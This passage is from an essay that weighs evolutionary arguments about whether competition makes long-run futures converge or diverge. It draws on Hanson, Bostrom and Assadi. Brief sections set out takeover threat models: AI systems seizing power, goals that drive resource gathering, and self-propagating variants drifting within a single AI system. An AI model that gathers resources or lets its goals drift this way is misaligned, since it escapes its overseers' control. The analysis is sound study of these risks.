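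Hanson's objection still applies to changes in human values that nobody chose. Even deliberate choice may not preserve values for long. If each generation passes on 95% of its values and approves of the changes to the other 5%, only about 36% of the original values will remain after 20 generations (0.95²⁰). Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether this would be a loss, because that depends on whether we judge it by the first generation's values or by those of each later generation.

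Hanson has three further doubts about the argument. He thinks joy may be common among minds, rather than a rare state that training would be unlikely to produce. He questions whether all our influence over AI must come early, since people might have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they want. He also thinks we can probably learn something about what a mind will want from its past selection or training.

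Two readers took up this last point in the comments on a repost of Hanson's essay. Falk Lieder argues that a taste for ice cream was a predictable kind of mistake. Animals need to detect when they have achieved something useful, such as finding nutritious food, but a detector can check only a few features, so it will also respond to new things that share those features. If developers can predict similar mistakes in AI systems, he suggests, they may be able to prevent them. Governments could also ban uses where mistakes are likely, much as they ban addictive drugs that imitate the brain's own signals.

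Erich Grunewald replies that this works for ice cream but not for more complicated preferences, such as the peahen's taste for enormous colourful tails. Nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from natural selection alone. He thinks we might be confident that a system will pursue some things its training never rewarded, without being able to say which. He doubts that knowing this would help much in designing a safer system.

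Both could be right, because they describe the outcome at different levels. How much a general prediction helps depends on what we need to do. For example, knowing that detectors can be fooled is a reason to test a system on unfamiliar inputs, even when we can't say which of them will fool it.

### When competition leads to the same end

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. They expect competition to make civilisations that start with very different values end up much alike.

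In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Minds that spent time on art, humour or friendship might lose out to minds that did nothing but work. In a more extreme version, minds would hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, which could leave a highly complex civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome.

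In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi examines whether competition could lead to an evolutionary future. Almost no one would have chosen such a future, but it need not be bad. Assadi's definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or regulated markets.

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their populations grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this outcome. Societies on several continents ended up farming, whatever they had valued beforehand.

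Competition could have a similar effect in the future in two ways. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices might take over and remain dominant indefinitely. Alternatively, competition might change what people or machines value, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose according to the values competition had given them. In one of Assadi's examples, a civilisation expands through space without central control, and groups that use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming more space might gradually lose ground to groups that don't.

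Many modern practices seem to contradict this picture. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes those countries less competitive. Political constitutions and religious traditions can also last for centuries even when more competitive ones are available.

Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. People are now rich enough to spend money on things that don't help them compete, but if total wealth eventually stops growing while the population keeps rising, income per person could fall back to subsistence. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions that suit it.

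To see the effect of rapid technological change, suppose that 10% of companies use a new way of organising work, and that the ratio of these companies to all others grows by 5% every ten years. They will make up half of all companies after about 450 years. But if a new technology removes their advantage after 50 years, they will have reached only about 12%. Competition may therefore produce convergence if technology settles down, but leave a lot of room for history and choice while technology keeps changing rapidly.

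### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that might each allow people to choose their future despite competition. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but harmful in the long run. It might arise if countries gradually gave up power to global institutions, or if one country conquered the others. Political units have tended to grow over human history, from small bands to large states, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, since even a million years is only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

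Another possibility is strong coordination between independent groups. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They enforced the system themselves. Countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But permanently coordinating every important kind of competition would be far harder.

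Reliable lie detectors might help leaders trust each other, and rival countries might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties. But Assadi also describes a programming contest that shows how such machines could be rigged. Contestants had to write software for checking that objects were real nuclear weapons, and to hide a flaw that would let a country cheat. The winning program looked harmless but could wrongly accept an object with very little nuclear material.

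The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing control of its future. Before long-distance sailing, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on some remote islands from farmers. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put distant groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, which could have a similar effect.

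If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability must be at least as high as the probability that all three are absent:

**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)**

Suppose someone thinks that each condition has a 60% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are. The probability that all three are absent is then 0.6³, or about 22%. To bring it below 1%, she would have to lower each 60% to about 21%. She would need to be fairly confident that each condition is present, though not nearly certain of any one. The actual probability could be higher than this minimum, because a world government could have the power to stop harmful competition and fail to use it. These figures also assume that humanity doesn't go extinct and AI systems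 don't seize power first, so Assadi would lower them to account for those risks.

The weak point is the assumption that uncontrolled competition would always lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Sometimes competition favours things people want, such as safer airlines. If there were a 22% chance that all three conditions were absent, but only half of the resulting futures were unwanted, this route would contribute 11%, not 22%. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, but argues that fitness and goodness are different properties that we have no reason to expect to match perfectly. That is a good reason to worry about missing the best possible future, but it doesn't show that competition would produce a terrible one.

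### Could a single AI system drift towards self-propagation?

A more ambitious form of the convergence argument applies even to an AI system that has no rivals. Suppose such a system runs its own mines, factories and power stations. Its parts wear out, so it must keep making new ones, and the parts and programs will vary. Variants that are kept or copied more often will become more common. Over time, the argument goes, the whole system will come to do whatever maintains and multiplies its parts. Machines can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill humans, so the conditions that suit them may not suit us.

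On this view, giving the system a harmless goal at the start would not be enough, because selection among its parts would eventually override the goal. People who accept the argument also doubt that the system could correct every harmful change, since it would have to anticipate how all of its parts would interact with the outside world.

Selection of this kind could be far too slow to matter if parts are rarely replaced. Suppose that one part in a million has a variant that favours its own spread, and that the ratio of such parts to others rises by 1% at each replacement. They will make up half of all parts after about 1,390 replacements. That takes about 6,900 years if parts last five years, but about 58 days if the variant is software that the system copies once an hour.

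The system could also stop the variant parts from spreading by finding and removing some of them. If it removes 2% at each replacement, their ratio to the other parts changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so they become rarer and never take over. Copying errors are especially easy to correct in software. Suppose the system stores three copies of a file, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position before the next check. If the system uses the majority value, it will get that position wrong only if at least two copies are wrong there, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion.

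Comparing copies works when there is a correct version to restore. A system that keeps learning is supposed to change, so it would need another way to tell useful changes from harmful ones. Selection would also favour the variants that its checks missed, just as antibiotics favour the bacteria they fail to kill. Critics reply that a system could keep its goals fixed and update only its knowledge, or that it might simulate the effects of a change before adopting it.

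Some supporters of the argument expect this process to cause human extinction within a few hundred years, while one critic doubts that its effects would be measurable before the Sun dies. Nobody has measured the strength of selection or the rate of correction in such a system, because no such system exists. The mechanism is possible, but a claim about its eventual result has little practical importance until we know roughly how fast it would work.

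### Can both inferences be right?

Arguing from evolution both that futures will diverge and that they will converge is inconsistent only if the same features of those futures are supposed to do both.

Suppose that two civilisations start 10 points apart on a scale of how efficiently they use energy and 10 points apart on a scale of artistic style. Wasting energy makes a civilisation less competitive, but its style has no effect. In each generation, the gap in efficiency shrinks by 10% while the gap in style grows by 10%. After 20 generations, they will be 1.2 points apart in efficiency and 67 points apart in style. Predictions of convergence and divergence would each be partly right.

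When the two inferences are compatible, this is usually why. In the yeast experiment, gains in fitness were largely predictable even though the mutations weren't. We might similarly predict that the AI systems that last longest will be good at obtaining computing power, without knowing how they will obtain it or what else they will do. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two ideas differently. They think that AI systems will have different, unpredictable goals, but that almost any goal would give a system a reason to gather resources.

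A future that nobody chooses could still vary between reruns. Arthur's model always ends in a monopoly that no buyer intended, but the winner varies. If competition between civilisations works the same way, every rerun could lead to an evolutionary future, but these futures could differ. Competition produces the same result from different starting points only if it keeps pushing towards a single outcome and nothing traps a civilisation on the way. If the fitness landscape has several peaks, competition could instead preserve the effects of an early accident.

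The inferences conflict when they concern the same feature at the same time. Someone can't consistently argue that the values of AI systems a million years from now could be almost anything, and also that competition will by then have eliminated every system that values anything except copying itself. If only one goal could survive, the claim that most possible goals are bad would also be irrelevant, because we would only need to know whether the surviving goal was bad.

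Futures could also diverge in one period and converge in another. Early differences might have large effects for 1,000 years, then disappear over the next 100,000 as competition removes them. Or two civilisations might develop in much the same way until each is safe from attack, then pursue quite different things. Ending competition could therefore make futures more varied. For example, if one government controlled the whole planet, the future might depend heavily on who ran it and what they wanted, which we couldn't work out from selection pressures.

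Which of the two inferences is correct also affects what people should do. If small early differences have lasting effects, the values developers give the first powerful AI systems could matter for a very long time, though it may be hard to know which values will have good effects. If competition will erase those differences, it makes more sense to try to change the competition, perhaps through treaties.

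Assadi is cautious about such attempts. He defines the tractability of a problem as the risk if nobody acts minus the risk if people make the best effort they reasonably can. If that effort would reduce the risk from 30% to 29%, the tractability is one percentage point. The stronger our reasons for thinking that competition overrides people's decisions, the less we should expect from a decision to stop competing. Some remedies would also create new dangers. A world government, for example, could become a tyranny with no outside rival to replace it or show its subjects a better way to live. Assadi thinks promoting coordination between countries may be more promising.
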